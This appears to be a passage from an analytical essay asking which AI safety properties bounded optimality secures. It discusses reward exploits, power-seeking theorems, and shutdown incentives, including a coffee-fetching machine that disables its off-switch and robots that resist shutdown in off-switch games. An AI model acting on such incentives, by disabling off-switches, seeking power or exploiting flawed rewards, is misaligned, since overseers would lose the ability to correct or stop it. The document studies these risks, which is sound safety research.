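The first and last steps use the limit on the gap, and the middle step holds because no program has a higher V than l_opt. The designer therefore loses at most 2e. She can lose that much. For example, if one program is worth 0.7 and another 0.5, but both score 0.6, then e is 0.1 and she loses 0.2 by picking the worse one.

The same steps show that a designer who accepts any program within d of the top score may lose up to 2e + d. When the objective is accurate everywhere, accepting a program that scores below the top only weakens the guarantee.

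Russell and Subramanian prove a similar bound, their Theorem 7, for a designer who learns the decision rules from experience. A learned rule may be up to ε worse than the best rule with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of its quality may be off by up to ε_q. The program she builds then loses at most

ε + 2ε_q

compared with the bounded-optimal one, with probability above 1 − m(δ + δ_q). Here m is the number of rules in the optimal program, and δ and δ_q are the chances that a rule or an estimate misses its limit. Replacing each rule in the optimal program with its learned counterpart costs at most ε, because a program's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. Choosing by estimated quality costs at most another 2ε_q, by the argument above. With ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01, three rules and both chances at 1%, the loss is at most 0.04 with probability above 94%.

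The two bounds have the same form but concern different errors. More training episodes reduce ε_q, which measures sampling error, but not e, which comes from scoring the letters by the wrong rule.

A bigger machine also doesn't reduce e, the largest gap between V and W. If it can still run every old program with the same results, all the old gaps remain, so the largest can only stay the same or grow. For r1, r2 and r3 the gap is zero. Adding the exploit that scores 0.9 and is worth −1 raises e to 1.9, so the bound now allows a loss of 3.8. That makes the bound useless, because even the worst of the four programs loses only 1.7.

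An exploit can make the bound loose even if it is never chosen. If the exploit scored 0.4 instead of 0.9, the gap would be 1.4, although with an 8-second deadline the designer would pick r3 and lose nothing. A tighter version avoids this, because the proof needs the limit for only two programs. The loss is at most the amount by which V overrates l_opt plus the amount by which it underrates l_true. The designer can measure the first amount by checking the true value of the program she chose, but to measure the second she would have to know which program she should have chosen.

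Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small limit on the difference between observed and true rewards, but noted that all their examples of faulty rewards violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. They also prove that some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and can go wrong in any way, every possible true reward has a mirror image, 1 minus that reward, which could have produced the same observations. The agent's true rewards in the two cases add up to the same total whatever it does, so any gain in one case is an equal loss in the other. A household robot that gets full reward for standing in the shower may suspect a faulty sensor, but the reward for baking cakes could be the faulty one. The proof covers every agent, however fast its machine.

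### Limited overfitting

A designer usually scores programs on a sample of episodes, so the highest score may be partly due to luck. Exact bounded optimality rules this out by definition, since V is the true average. When only a sample is available, having fewer candidate programs reduces the error.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the designer tests N programs on n independent episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one program's sample average is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The chance that any of the N is off by that much is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, she needs

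n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

episodes. By the 2e argument, the program with the best sample average then loses at most 2ε of the stated score. The table shows the number of episodes for ε = 0.05 and δ = 1%.

| Candidate programs | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| The mail sorter's 40 networks | 1,800 |
| All sets of those networks, run in order of quality | 6,600 |
| Every program of 1 kilobyte | 1.1 million |
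| Every program of 8 megabytes | 9.3 billion |

So limiting memory secures something here but limiting speed doesn't, because a slower processor leaves N unchanged. The formula also holds whatever the right program looks like. Russell and Subramanian rely on similar results from agnostic learning when they learn one rule for each possible running time.

None of this corrects a wrong objective, and more accurate testing can favor an exploit. Suppose that, by the stated objective, an exploit succeeds in 72% of episodes and r3 succeeds in 70%, but only r3 does what the designer wants. If she tests each on 100 separate episodes, the exploit scores higher about 60% of the time. With 10,000 episodes each, it scores higher 99.9% of the time.

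### Plans that need more computation than M has

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that the machine M can run, so it won't carry out a plan that no such program can carry out in time. This is the clearest safety property that comes from the machine itself. It holds under any objective, even a badly flawed one, and needs no testing.

To rely on this protection, the designer has to show that every possible program for the plan exceeds M's limits, not just the programs anyone has thought of. This is sometimes easy. For example, a sorter that can read only ten characters before its deadline can't make its action depend on the eleventh. For most plans it is very hard, because someone may find a quicker method. The protection fails if the program already stores the result of the hard computation or if another computer supplies it.

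An exploit also doesn't need the best possible plan. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the argument that AI can't take over the world because complexity theory limits what any real system can compute. By the same reasoning, he writes, Hitler could never have conquered the world, because supplying an army in North America would have required solving NP-hard problems (problems with no known method that is always both fast and exact). People routinely organize supply lines without exact solutions. A proof that M can't compute the best version of a plan is therefore little assurance of safety if M can compute a decent one.

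### Behaviour in unfamiliar environments

A program's value V is an average over a given collection of environments, so its behavior in environments outside the collection doesn't affect V. If a bounded-optimal program is changed only in how it behaves in those outside environments, the new program is also bounded-optimal, provided it fits on M. For example, if a mail sorter is scored only on domestic letters, one optimal program may reject a foreign letter while another runs the belt backwards. A full memory might exclude the bad instructions, but it might equally exclude a check that would stop the belt.

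Rare environments inside the collection get only slight protection. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and an environment has a probability of one in a million, the worst possible behaviour there lowers V by at most one millionth. A program that gains two millionths elsewhere by dropping a safety check ranks higher than one that keeps the check.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. If he is right, the remedy is to train on more varied environments, and a machine too small to handle them all would limit that remedy. Even a broad set of training environments can go out of date. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their learning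 results require the environment to stay the same, while an agent that learns may change the episodes it meets later.

### Ease of inspection

Even on a small machine, the optimal program may be hard for people to read. Russell and Subramanian warn that the details of optimal designs may be "rather arcane", and they expect learning processes to play a large part in finding them. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

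In the definition of bounded optimality, V depends on a program only through its behaviour on the machine M, so a clearly written program and a scrambled one that behaves the same way have the same value. If the clear version takes a millisecond longer and the delay lowers its score, only the scrambled one can be optimal.

Checking every internal state is feasible only on tiny machines. A program with just 100 bits of working memory has 2^100 possible states, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Allowing only readable programs does help. Russell and Subramanian considered only sequences of networks, so anyone can see the order in which the mail sorter runs them, but the networks themselves are no easier to read.

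### Low impact

An agent has low impact if it does its task while changing little else. Limiting an agent's computation doesn't guarantee low impact, because great damage can take very little computing. For example, a single instruction can open a dam's gates. If the stated objective rewards the flow of water and leaves out the town downstream, the best program for even the slowest controller opens the gates.

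A designer can put low impact into the objective instead. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to do other tasks. A factory robot that smashes equipment can no longer do the jobs that need it, so the penalty discourages the smashing even if nobody listed the equipment as valuable. Turner found that the method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds even when he generated the other tasks at random, and he later applied it to larger environments based on the Game of Life. On a fixed machine, the best program under such an objective would have low impact to the extent that the penalty measures impact correctly.

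### The tendency to gain power

Staying switched on and keeping options open help with many goals, so an agent might seek power even if no one asked it to. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing *retargetable* if changing its objective can redirect it, as in the Pac-Man example.

Their theorem compares a small set of outcomes A with a larger set B. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping labels that each turn A into a different part of B. The values of any utility function can be assigned to the outcomes in different ways. Each assignment that makes the agent favour A can be turned into n assignments that make it favour B, by swapping the values of A with those of each copy in turn, and no assignment is counted twice. So at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A. If there is one way to be switched off and 500 comparable ways to stay on, at least 500 times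 as many assignments favour staying on.

The proof covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, whether or not it maximizes. Turner and Tadepalli list satisficing, the softened choice rule, taking the best of k random options and even minimizing utility. They also include quantilizing, but only from a base distribution that makes every option equally likely. The result doesn't cover a quantilizer based on careful human behaviour, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't change what people usually do.

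The theorem may not apply to bounded optimality, where the relevant choice is the designer's choice of a program. Each program on M produces some distribution over outcomes, and the bounded-optimal one produces the distribution with the highest expected utility, so the designer's way of choosing meets the theorem's condition on how choices are made. But the theorem also requires the set of options to stay the same when the labels are swapped, and a limited machine may break that symmetry.

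A maximizing Pac-Man avoids the ghost in four of the six ways of assigning utilities to death, the cherry and the apple. If M is too slow to find a way to the apple, only death and the cherry remain, and Pac-Man survives in three of the six. If M can't reach the cherry either, Pac-Man dies whatever the objective. In this example, a slow machine weakens the tendency to avoid the ghost and can remove it.

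But breaking the symmetry isn't always enough. Suppose M can always reach the cherry, but each attempt to reach the apple has a 50% chance of ending in death. Swapping the cherry and the apple would give a set of options that M doesn't have, so the theorem no longer applies. Heading for the fruit still has the highest expected utility in four of the six assignments.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example of a weak learning algorithm having the same effect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the early game-playing system DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it anywhere else. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores the game much better, to be far easier to redirect. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able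 to learn many different tasks.

Thorstad doubts that such theorems show AI to be dangerous. He criticizes an earlier version for optimal agents, but he expects many of his points to carry over. One is that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Another is that a count over rearranged objectives reveals little about an agent with one particular objective, because that agent maximizes its own values, not a shuffled version of them.

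His counterexample, Dreamland, replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most objectives favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all those states alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

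These objections are good reasons not to predict from the theorem alone that a given agent will seek power. But a safety guarantee would have to show that the agent won't seek power, and bounded optimality doesn't imply that. If getting a second battery raises the average score and M can run a program that gets one, a program that passes up the battery and gains nothing in its place isn't optimal.

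### Accepting shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives two definitions of an agent that accepts shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's definition requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. An earlier and broader definition by Nate Soares and colleagues also requires the agent to repair the button if it breaks.

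Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee that a machine will leave its off-switch alone. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the machine off on the way, and disabling the switch costs 0.01. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.95 on average, and disabling it scores 0.99. If the machine has room for the few instructions needed to disable the switch, a program that leaves the switch alone isn't bounded-optimal.

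Russell's own remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses this remedy using a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0.

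A rational human lets the robot act only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the robot could get by deciding for itself. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 7 because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. If the robot were certain of U, it would gain nothing by waiting.

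If the human makes the wrong choice with probability x, waiting is worth 7 − 10x, so the robot prefers to wait only if x is below 0.3. In general, with these payoffs, the robot waits when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good therefore acts without waiting for a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the human errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

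Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions closely track what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. Sometimes it is right for Δ to be negative: they point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

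This argument doesn't depend on the machine M. A robot with unlimited computing power has the same reason to wait, and being slow doesn't give the coffee machine a reason to wait. A designer can combine the two ideas by averaging V over the objectives the human might have. The best program for M then waits when waiting has the highest average value, provided there is time for an answer. The time limit removes the incentive to ask if, for example, the human needs ten seconds to reply and the deadline is in eight.

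The remedy has other weaknesses:

- The robot may have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it might then disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.
- Too much uncertainty makes the robot useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a narrow balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too hesitant to help.
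- A robot that knows something the human doesn't may resist shutdown even if it shares her aims, according to work by Garber and colleagues that *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites.
- Obedience can cost the human something. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a robot with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her inferred preferences than by following her orders.

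The human's limited rationality, rather than the robot's, matters here. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off-switch. If the human's rationality is bounded, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty about the objective, but they also change the agent's preferences and leave its hardware alone. Thornley would give the agent no preference between longer and shorter lives. Conitzer suggests making shutdown the agent's main goal, with the useful task as a second goal in case it fails to get itself switched off. He writes that no harm is done if it simply switches itself off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts a given goal into one that meets both of Thornley's conditions. A bounded-optimal program could serve any of these objectives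 if M can run a program that does so, but it would accept shutdown because of the objective.

The table lists what the limit on the machine contributes to each property.

| Property | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest stated score that M allows | Secured | True by definition |
| No behaviour that M can't produce | Secured | The program has to run on M |
| No exploits that take long computation to find | Secured under a condition | Neither the program's stored data nor another computer supplies the result |
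| Real worth within 2e of the best | Secured under a condition | Stated and real values differ by at most e for every program M can run |
| Limited overfitting | Secured under a condition | Enough test episodes for the number of candidate programs |
| Ease of inspection | Secured under a condition | The designer allows only readable programs |
| Good behaviour in unfamiliar environments | Not secured | Those environments don't affect the score |
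| Low impact | Not secured | Great damage can take little computation |
| No tendency to gain power | Not secured | Power often raises the score; a slow machine may or may not put it out of reach |
| Accepting shutdown | Not secured | Depends on the objective |
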